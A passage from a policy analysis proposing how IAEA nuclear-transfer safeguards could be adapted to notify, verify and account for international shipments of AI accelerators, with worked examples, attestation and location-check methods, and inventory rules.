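| One buyer, three data centres in one country | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| One buyer, three countries | No notice | Notice | No notice |

Under paragraph 92, shipments are added up by receiving State, which also seems the best basis for accelerators. A buyer can easily avoid a count by buyer by setting up new companies, and a count by site misses chips that the buyer later moves to another building. A government can count shipments to a country without investigating who owns the recipients.

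The drawback is that small shipments to a large market would almost always need notice. If dozens of companies in one country import a few servers every week, their combined total will soon pass 100 reference chips. The exporting State could instead send a monthly list of the small shipments planned for each country, with a university's order of two servers taking up one line.

Every notice should also name the buyer and the site, even though the threshold depends on the State. The monitoring body could then also add up shipments by buyer or site and notice, for example, that one company was receiving 96 reference chips in each of three countries.

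Three months is probably too short a period for adding up accelerator shipments. A buyer could receive nearly 100 reference chips every three months without notice. After a year it would have almost 400, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about two months. The additional protocol's rules on less refined uranium for non-nuclear uses are a better model. According to the IAEA's guidance, States add up small imports of this material over a whole year and across all supplying countries. The same method would stop a buyer from avoiding notice by using suppliers in different countries.

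#### How many notices this would produce

To estimate roughly how many notices would be needed, suppose that 20 million reference chips cross a border each year on their way to data centres. Of these, 18 million travel in large consignments averaging 2,000 chips, 1.5 million in medium consignments averaging 300, and 500,000 in small consignments averaging 20. If all the large consignments are above 1,000 reference chips and all the medium ones are between 100 and 1,000, a threshold of 1,000 would cover 9,000 shipments a year and 90% of the computing power. With one notice from each of the two States, that makes 18,000 notices. A threshold of 100 would cover 14,000 shipments and 97.5% of the computing power, and produce 28,000 notices. Including all 25,000 small consignments separately would bring the total to 78,000 notices. Real trade could differ from these assumptions by a large factor,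 but even the highest figure is less than a tenth of the 900,000 or so transactions that States report to the IAEA each year.

### Serial numbers instead of batches

An accelerator remains a separate object with its own serial number, unlike a nuclear batch. If a factory ships 720 accelerators and the data centre receives 719, the difference can't be due to weighing error.

A serial number is useful only if it still identifies the same hardware after assembly. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators that work together, there are several levels to choose from:

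| Level | Number in ten racks | Does its identity survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Piece of silicon | 1,440 | Nobody can see it once it is inside the package. |
| Accelerator (a package with two pieces of silicon) | 720 | Yes, until someone scraps it. |
| Board with two accelerators | 360 | Yes, but a repair could replace an accelerator. |
| Server tray with two boards | 180 | Yes, but a technician could swap a board. |
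| Rack | 10 | Yes, but a technician could swap whole trays. |

The accounts should therefore list each accelerator as a separate item. If they listed only racks, a data centre could remove half the trays from a rack and still show an inspector the right rack number. Inspectors could not easily read a label on each accelerator, because cooling equipment covers it, but data-centre accelerators generally also have an electronic identifier that software can read while the machine is running.

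The list should also show which board, tray and rack each accelerator belongs to. If a technician in Spain later moves a tray to another rack, the accelerators keep their identities, and the data centre only has to update their location. A recipient could also renumber a rack without preventing a match, because the 72 accelerator numbers inside would stay the same.

The factory may not know all the serial numbers two weeks before packing, since it may replace faulty parts during final tests. Paragraph 92 requires only the expected quantity, and only if possible. A notice for accelerators could likewise give the model and the expected quantity. The exporting State would send the serial numbers when the factory closed the crates.

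### When an accelerator is "prepared for shipping"

Disconnecting a complete rack after its final factory test is the equivalent of packing nuclear fuel. Until then, an inspector can read all 72 electronic identifiers in a few minutes, but once the rack is crated, the inspector can see only the crate.

A large order may go through this process more than once. Most advanced accelerators start as silicon wafers in Taiwan. Factories there cut the wafers into chips and package them with memory, which often comes from South Korea. Other companies mount the accelerators on boards and build servers and racks, either in Taiwan or in countries such as Mexico or the United States.

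The accounts could begin when an accelerator passes its first test as a finished package, because nobody can confirm its performance before then. A government could report wafers and untested silicon more simply, much as States report exports of yellowcake. After that point, each border crossing above the threshold would need its own pair of notices. If boards go from Taiwan to Mexico and finished racks containing them then go to Spain, the same accelerators would need two pairs of notices.

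The monitoring body could mistake these for two separate supplies unless the notices referred to each other. Under the voluntary scheme in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/207/Add.2*, nuclear-weapon States name the company that prepares the material and the company that receives it. If a second State processes the material before it goes to a third, they also name the State and company of final destination. The notice for the boards leaving Taiwan could likewise name the Spanish buyer, if the manufacturer already knew who it was.

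Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments do not recognise it as a State. The IAEA has applied nuclear safeguards there for decades, so this should be possible. But China might object to an arrangement that treated Taiwan like any other party.

#### Whether two weeks is practical

Two weeks' notice should be manageable for most large orders. Buyers generally order large systems months ahead, and some exporters already face the longer American and Malaysian notice periods. The US rules of August 2026 also required a purchase order with each licence application for AI chips, so some of the information in an advance notice is already written down well before the factory packs the order.

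Last-minute changes would be harder to handle for accelerators than for nuclear fuel. A fuel plant makes assemblies for a particular type of reactor, so it can't easily sell them to somebody else the week before packing. Racks are much more standardised, so if a customer in Spain delays payment, the supplier might redirect ten racks to Japan within days. The IAEA's model arrangements allow shorter notice where the normal deadline would delay a shipment, but frequent changes of buyer could make this exception the usual practice. An agreement on accelerators could set an absolute minimum notice period of, say, three working days.

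Repairs should cause little trouble. A replacement tray with four GB200 accelerators counts as only 10 reference chips, so it could go on the monthly list. If a tray failed after the exporting State had sent its list, the State could add the replacement to it later.

Air freight mainly affects the importing State's notice. A ship may take weeks to deliver nuclear fuel, which leaves time to send the import notice during the voyage. A cargo aircraft can deliver racks the next day. If the data centre unpacks them within a week of departure, a deadline of seven days before unpacking would fall before the aircraft leaves. The importing State would have to prepare its notice from the supplier's plans, and the supplier would have to tell the buyer about any change immediately.

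### A notice for ten racks

Suppose a factory in Mexico sells ten GB200 NVL72 racks to a data-centre company in Spain. Nvidia's published performance for one rack is 720 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, counting sparse calculations. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. The dense figure is half as high, at 360 petaflops, so the calculation is:

- one rack: 360,000 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 2.88 million TPP;
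- one accelerator: 2.88 million ÷ 72 = 40,000 TPP;
- ten racks: 28.8 million TPP, or 1,800 reference chips.

The shipment is 18 times the suggested threshold, and a single rack would also exceed it. Mexico's notice could read as follows:

| Entry | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 720 accelerators; 28.8 million TPP; 1,800 reference chips | Paragraph 92, with a new unit |
| Composition | Nvidia GB200, 40,000 TPP each (dense) | Paragraph 92, adapted |
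| Physical form | Ten complete racks, each with 18 server trays | IAEA model form |
| Packaging | Ten wooden crates with lids that an inspector could seal | IAEA model form |
| Serial numbers | To follow when the factory closes the crates | New |
| Place of origin | Assembly plant, Ciudad Juárez | Paragraph 92, adapted |
| Recipient | Data-centre company, Madrid, with the name of any parent company | Voluntary nuclear scheme; parent company is new |
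| Destination | Spain; data centre near Zaragoza | Paragraph 92; site required, as in the additional protocol |
| Preparation for shipping | 7 to 9 June 2027, in the plant's test hall | Paragraph 92 |
| Transport | Cargo aircraft to Madrid, then lorry | IAEA model form |
| Dispatch and arrival | 10 June; 11 June | Paragraph 92 |
| Transfer of responsibility | On arrival at the data centre, 11 June | Paragraph 92 |
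| Earlier notice | Reference number for the boards from Taiwan | New |

Paragraph 92 requires a notice to identify the destination only by State, but a notice for accelerators would need a more exact destination because a national total doesn't show which data centre to check. The additional protocol already requires exporting States to report where the recipient intends to use specified nuclear equipment. These reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so a State could report an export of 1 January as late as 30 May. Accelerators are more like this equipment than like uranium, but a report five months later would come too late for an inspector to see the racks before they were shipped.

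The Spanish notice would repeat the description of the racks, name Mexico as the shipping State and add the date and place of unpacking. The timetable could look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The companies sign the contract. |
| 24 May | Last day for Mexico's notice to arrive |
| 7 June | The factory begins disconnecting and packing the racks. Last day for Spain's notice to arrive |
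| 9 June | The factory closes the last crate, and Mexico sends the serial numbers. |
| 10 June | The aircraft leaves Mexico. |
| 11 June | The racks reach the data centre, and Spain assumes responsibility. |
| 14 June | The data centre begins unpacking. |
| 21 June | The racks begin operating. |
| 30 July | Last day for both States' accounting reports, if they follow the nuclear deadline |

At half their maximum speed for 16-bit calculations, these racks could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 13 days. So by 4 July, almost four weeks before the accounting reports were due, they could complete a training run that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. Advance notice would matter more for accelerators than for uranium, because a State that diverts uranium usually still has to spend time enriching it or building a weapon. Accelerators are ready to use almost as soon as they arrive, so the monthly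 accounting reports would probably come too late.

### Customers and capacity

Companies would have good reasons to dislike these notices. Mexico's notice shows that a particular company will soon add 1,800 reference chips near Zaragoza. A competitor could use this to estimate the company's plans, and a rival chip supplier could approach the same customer. Investors could trade on the information before the company announced its expansion. Thieves would learn when a shipment worth tens of millions of dollars was due to leave the factory.

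Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 keeps information from other States and restricts access to it within the IAEA. Only staff who need specific information for their safeguards work may have it, and the Board may receive it only as far as necessary. Paragraph 8 adds that the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs. For accelerators, the minimum would include the number, performance, location and dates, but not the price, the data centre's customers or the models they plan to train.

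A State could also give each company a code and keep the list of names at its own offices for the monitoring body to consult. Paragraph 8 allows a similar procedure for sensitive nuclear plant designs, which inspectors can examine in the State without taking copies away. But if Spain and Japan gave the same company different codes, the monitoring body could not easily add up that company's purchases. The codes would have to be the same in every country, and someone would need to keep track of which companies belonged to the same group.

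Published totals could also reveal a company's capacity. Paragraph 5 allows the IAEA to publish summarised information only if the Board decides to and the States concerned agree. The IAEA's model arrangements permit a list of facilities and approximate national totals in effective kilograms, in four broad categories of material. A national total in reference chips would reveal little about any one company in the United States, but in a country with only one large data centre it would reveal the operator's capacity almost exactly. The monitoring body might therefore have to publish a combined total for several small countries.

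These rules can't prevent espionage or leaks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could expose sensitive information. The risk is probably greater for accelerators than for reactor fuel, because others can infer a lot about a company's or government's AI plans from its computing capacity. Exporters already give some of the same details to the US government, but they may trust it more than an international body whose staff come from rival countries. These concerns are a good reason to limit what the notices contain and who can read them, but a notice without quantities or locations would be useless.

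Military data centres would be the hardest case. The nuclear exception for military uses such as submarine fuel (paragraph 14) lets a State keep classified details secret, but the IAEA still learns the total quantity. Governments would probably demand a similar exception for accelerators, which would leave a much larger gap if the agreement was also meant to limit military AI. A State could move 100,000 reference chips into a military programme, and the monitoring body would know how many there were but not what they were used for.

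## How accelerator shipments could be checked and their arrival confirmed

An inspector could check the ten racks from Mexico more thoroughly than a shipment of nuclear fuel, because a working accelerator's identity can be verified electronically. Keeping track of the accelerators after delivery would be harder, because a receipt shows only that they reached the data centre near Zaragoza, not where they are three months later or who is using them.

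### Checks at the assembly plant

The inspector should reach Ciudad Juárez before the factory begins disconnecting the racks on 7 June. Each accelerator contains a secret cryptographic key, which the manufacturer can link to its serial number. The check has three steps:

1. The inspector's computer sends the accelerator a new random number.
2. The accelerator signs the number with its key and returns it.
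3. The computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

This procedure, called attestation, gives much better evidence than a label, which anyone can print. The factory can't replay an old response, because the random number is different each time. The inspector could check all 720 accelerators this way and compare the results with the list of serial numbers that Mexico sends on 9 June.

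A correct response could come from accelerators in another building that the factory has connected by cable to a dummy rack in front of the inspector. To check for this, the inspector could pick some of the 180 server trays at random and have staff move them to a test bench with no outside connection, where the right four accelerators in each tray should still respond. If nine trays were dummies, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 66% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 98% of the time.

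Someone might also steal an accelerator's key and have a decoy respond in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its attestation system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Such people might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase the same counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

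The sample was small, and the researchers have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a change in temperature. A fingerprint taken in Mexico might therefore not match one taken from the same chip in Spain.

Once the inspector has checked a rack and watched staff crate it, a seal on the crate would let a colleague in Spain confirm that nobody had opened it. Customs or airport security officers might have to break the seal on the way. This would matter less than with nuclear fuel, because the seal is needed mainly for the days when the accelerators have no power, and they can identify themselves again when the data centre switches them on.

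### Who is responsible for the racks on the way

Paragraph 91 deals with one exporting and one importing State, but a single rack can involve companies from several countries. For example, an American company might sell the racks, a Taiwanese company assemble them in Mexico, an Irish leasing company own them and a Spanish company run the data centre. If responsibility followed ownership, Ireland would be responsible for accelerators that never entered the country. Responsibility could also change during the flight if the leasing company sold them to a company in another country.

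It would be simpler for responsibility to follow the hardware and pass from Mexico to Spain on delivery, as the notice states. The records would still name the owner, because the owner may later decide to move the racks.

Belfield's proposed chain of custody would also make the latest holder in the chain answer for a diverted chip, which gives each company a reason to make sure that the next one receives it. In this example, the assembler would be responsible until the carrier signed for the crates, and the carrier until the data centre signed for them. If a crate disappeared, Mexico would know which company to question.

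American law doesn't yet work this way. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. A foreign reseller is liable, but American officials may be unable to see its records without help from its government.

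Exempting transit countries from reporting is also riskier for accelerators than for reactor fuel. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites a California server dealer whom US authorities arrested on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. An agreement could require a transit country to report any consignment that stays longer than, say, seven days or leaves for a destination other than the one in the notice.

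Remote location checks can't work while the racks are in transit, because accelerators in a crate have no power or network connection. The monitoring body would have to rely on the dates in the notice. If the accelerators had not responded by 21 June, when the racks should begin operating, the body could ask Spain and Mexico where they were.

### Three ways to confirm arrival

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
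|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The operator accepts responsibility for the listed accelerators. | The operator can sign for accelerators that never arrived. |
| Physical count | The accelerators are in the building on the day of the visit. | Visits are expensive, and dummies can fool an inspector who reads only labels. |
| Remote location check | An accelerator with the right key is within a certain distance of a known server. | The check is imprecise and works only when the accelerator is running. |

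The signed receipt is the cheapest method and should come first. The operator could sign the list of 720 serial numbers within three working days of delivery. This would at least establish which company has to explain a later shortfall.

A physical count needs to include attestation. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas carrying manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have missed the substitution. Attestation would have exposed it, because the replicas could not have signed a random number.

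A video tour costs less than a visit. Because software can generate fake video in real time, the inspector should give unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

The monitoring body could also ask the operator to send it a particular accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the United States give companies 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, chosen at random by serial number, to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve the chip from another country in time. They rate both this method and on-site inspection as highly effective, based on their own judgement rather than tests. With GB200 racks, the operator would probably have to send a whole tray, because the accelerators are mounted on its boards.

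### How accurate remote location checks are

A remote location check measures how long a signal takes to travel. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the accelerator a random number and times the signed response. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of fibre between the landmark and the accelerator.

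Suppose the monitoring body has a landmark in Madrid, about 270 kilometres from Zaragoza, and the response takes 6 milliseconds. The accelerator can then be no more than 600 kilometres away by fibre. This rules out China, but not Portugal or southern France. Landmarks in other cities would narrow the area, but internet delays also depend on route and traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively imprecise.

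A dishonest operator could move the racks abroad and leave equipment in Zaragoza to relay the landmark's messages to them. The relay adds travel time, which the landmark can detect only if it exceeds the normal variation in response times. Each extra millisecond allowed for this variation lets the operator move the racks up to 100 kilometres farther away.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this attack over ordinary 5G and over their own system, 5G CATS, which uses a faster and more predictable kind of 5G connection:

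| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the fastest honest response and the cut-off | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated relay distance that fits in this time | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay distance from which every check failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

Even the better result would not always be enough to identify the right country, since Singapore is much less than 300 kilometres from the data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The simulation also had only one chip using an otherwise idle cell. The system requires a 5G radio inside the chip's package, which current data-centre accelerators lack.

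False alarms are another problem. Rajaraman and colleagues set the cut-off so that one honest response in a thousand would fail. If the monitoring body checked each of the 720 accelerators once a day, it could expect about five false alarms a week. They therefore flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. In their simulation, this rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips and all 20 of those relayed over 100 kilometres. But at that distance the median chip took 374 checks to flag, more than a year of daily checks. The monitoring body would have to check much more often to catch a short move quickly.

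Fingerprints are hard to combine with location checks because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who found a way to run the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay to a chip 2,900 kilometres away. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip.

#### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers location checks in Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install to monitor their chips. According to The Decoder, the program measures delays to Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

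In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the program. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

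A check that identifies only the country could confirm that the racks had reached Spain, but not that they were near Zaragoza. The operator can also disable or remove software it installed itself, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, so the monitoring body would have to treat a missing response as a failed check.

An international agreement would probably also need its own landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements, and a country such as China would have little reason to trust servers run by an American company. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks, so cost should not be the main obstacle.

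#### The dispute over feasibility

American chip companies have questioned whether location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. According to Infobae, they put nothing in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

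Critics also fear that a tracking requirement would let a government switch chips off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill rules out requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. Confirming delivery doesn't require such a mechanism. The 5G CATS design, however, stops a chip from computing if it keeps failing its location checks.

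### When the recipient is outside the agreement

Under paragraph 94, a recipient outside IAEA safeguards has three months to confirm a nuclear transfer. If the ten racks went to a country outside the accelerator agreement on the same dates, the same rule would give the recipient until 11 September. By then the racks could have completed six of the training runs that Scher and colleagues would prohibit.

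The exporting State could instead be required to arrange confirmation within 14 days of the expected arrival date in its notice (by 25 June in this example). Because the deadline is counted from the expected date, it would apply even if the racks never arrived. The recipient would return a signed list of serial numbers and, once the accelerators were running, signed responses from them. The exporting State could verify those responses without trusting the recipient's government.

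One confirmation would not be enough, because no inspector would notice if someone later moved the racks. Mexico could make regular location checks and occasional return requests a condition of the sale. If the recipient stopped cooperating, Mexico would have no right to enter the data centre, but it could refuse to sell the recipient more accelerators. Belfield argues that withholding supplies is an effective sanction because chips become outdated quickly and companies must keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

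### Matching the two lists

Matching should be much easier for accelerators than for nuclear material, where software matches only about a quarter of foreign transfers. Mexico sends a list of 720 serial numbers, Spain sends a list of those that arrived, and a computer looks for numbers that appear on only one list. Because each accelerator keeps its own number, the data centre can also mix deliveries from several suppliers.

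Some errors would remain. Suppose the factory finds a faulty tray after Mexico sends its list on 9 June and replaces it before the flight. Both lists contain 720 numbers, so counting them wouldn't reveal the change, but only 716 match. Four accelerators seem to have disappeared, and four others have arrived without a shipment record. The factory should correct its list and record that the faulty tray is still in Juárez, because until then the monitoring body can't distinguish the replacement from theft.

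Other common events could cause similar gaps:

| Event | What goes wrong | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre returns a faulty tray to Mexico. | Spain's accounts still include four accelerators that have left. | Both States report the return as a new transfer. |
| A technician replaces one accelerator on a board. | The tray keeps its number, but one accelerator inside is different. | The data centre reports the old and new accelerator numbers. |
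| A company builds used boards into new servers. | The old server numbers disappear. | The company links the accelerator numbers to the new servers. |
| A clerk enters board numbers instead of accelerator numbers. | None of the entries match. | The software rejects numbers in the wrong format. |

The same serial number might also appear in two countries at once. The cause could be a typing error, a copied label or an extracted key. The monitoring body should ask both data centres to have their accelerator sign a new random number at the same moment. If both produce a valid signature, the key has been compromised, and an inspector would have to examine the hardware.

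As with uranium, matching would not help if both governments concealed a shipment.

### Why a receipt needs an inventory

A receipt for nuclear material is useful because it goes into an inventory that inspectors later check. Data centres generally have no comparable inventory checked by outside inspectors. The Spanish operator could sign for 720 accelerators in June and secretly send two racks to another country in August, and the records of the original shipment would still match.

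Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that American inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. BIS's export records total past shipments but don't show what a site holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although one class of approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

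An agreement would therefore need a continuing account for each data centre:

*expected stock = last verified count + receipts − shipments − scrapped accelerators*

If the data centre near Zaragoza had 1,440 accelerators at its last count, received 720, sent away 144 and scrapped 6, it should have 2,010. Even one missing accelerator would need an explanation. The first count would have to include accelerators that the data centre bought before the agreement.

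#### Scrapped accelerators

Operators could hide diverted accelerators among those they report as scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The rate for GB200s may differ, but if it were the same, a company with 100,000 of them would replace about 450 a year. If it instead reported 450 working GB200s as scrapped and sold them, the buyer would have the equivalent of 1,125 H100s, enough for a prohibited training run in about three weeks.

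The rules could require the operator to keep broken accelerators until an inspector has seen them. But a dead accelerator can't sign a random number, so the inspector would have to rely on its label and appearance. Someone could present a different broken chip with a copied label.

#### How often to count

The monitoring body could automate much of the counting by querying every running accelerator for its ID once a day. Spares in a storeroom have no power, so inspectors would have to count them or seal the room. Inspectors would also need to visit occasionally to check the responses were not coming from somewhere else.

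Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough to detect diversion, because a data centre that trains the most advanced models needs so many chips. But if training runs were limited to 10²⁴ operations, about 300 GB200s could complete a prohibited run in a month, and occasional audits might easily miss so few chips.

A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes a stricter alternative. Governments would accept continuous monitoring of declared groups of chips. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If the monitoring body could not tell whether chips were being used for prohibited purposes, the operator would have to switch them off. This would make a false inventory much harder to maintain, but it would require far more access than routine nuclear safeguards give the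 IAEA at most plants.

### Chips that foreign customers use remotely

Even a perfect inventory doesn't show who is using the accelerators. A State that wants plutonium for a bomb must have the material at some point, but an AI developer can rent accelerators over the internet. If the Spanish operator rented five of its ten racks to a company with a Chinese parent, the receipt, the physical count and the location checks would all still be correct.

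Those five racks have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, above the 12 million limit in the American remote-access rule of November 2026. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. According to National Law Review, exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat missing information as a warning sign.

The legal basis for the rule is open to question. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing that existing law did not. An international agreement could avoid this uncertainty by covering remote use explicitly.

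#### Records of use

Advocates of AI chip controls propose checking how much computing each customer receives. Under Avellar and Grunewald's version, cloud companies would calculate each customer's total from this formula and report it twice a year:

*operations = maximum operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of accelerators*

Utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that the customer's program achieves. If a customer uses five racks for 30 days at 50% utilisation, the racks perform about 1.17 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations, just above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. At 40%, the total is 0.93 × 10²⁴, just below the limit. An operator could therefore hide a prohibited run by reporting a slightly lower utilisation, unless inspectors could check the reported figure against the racks' power consumption.

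A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Their twice-yearly reports would come too late to stop a training run that takes a month.

More detailed checks would examine the computation itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that States could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One verification scheme requires special hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that all sides trust, where they could check computations without exposing private data. States would still need transfer records and inventories to know where to install the hardware.

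This approach could show that a customer had not exceeded a limit on training, but it might not identify the customer. If an agreement restricted access by particular countries or companies, a front company in Spain could rent the racks for a prohibited user. The operator would have to investigate who owned its customers, and inspectors would have to check that it had done so properly.
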